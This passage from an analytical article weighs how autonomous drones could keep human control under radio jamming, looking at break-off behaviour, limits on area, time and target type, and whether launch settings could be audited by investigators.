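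He sees three options. The drone could hand control back to a person before it strikes, but that requires the link that jamming has cut. It could make the legal judgements itself, but experts widely agree that current software can't weigh civilian harm against military gain. Or it could break off the attack whenever it meets a situation it wasn't built to judge. This is technically the easiest option, but the drone would often abort, because even likely damage to a civilian car or house has to be weighed against the military gain.

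Breaking off is also the option that jamming can't defeat. The Israeli Harpy, an anti-radar weapon that Sari describes, already does a simple version of this. It circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library and dives on a match, but breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. Radar signals are easier to tell apart than trucks, and civilians rarely stand beside a military radar. A drone over a city would need to reliably detect people and buildings near its target in the last few seconds, using a cheap camera.

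Sari's objection is weaker where the limits on an attack leave little room for harmful mistakes. If a drone may attack only tanks, for ten minutes, over a stretch of front that civilians have left, almost anything it could mistake for a tank is another military object or empty ground, so the person who launches it can reasonably answer for the result. If it may attack any truck along 20 kilometres of a road that civilians use, no time limit makes up for the fact that no person has checked the truck.

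The strike on Zaporizhzhia shows that confining a drone to a small area does not by itself protect civilians. If the investigators are right, the crew sent the drone to a single petrol station, and the flight probably took well under an hour. Three people died because the station was beside an apartment building and was a type of target that civilians use. Limits on area, time and target type work as human control only if the person who sets them considers who lives there, and a government that wants to hit the petrol station can set the same limits.

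Limits are also harder for outsiders to check than a live link. In Kherson, UN investigators got their evidence from pilots' videos. A time limit or a list of permitted targets is a software setting, which the maker keeps secret and the explosion usually destroys. Sari would let a machine do part of the checking only if its user can foresee how it will do this and account for it afterwards. An army could meet that condition by storing the settings for every launch and opening them to investigators. The expert group's cuts in September included references to predictability and traceability, which would have pointed towards such records.
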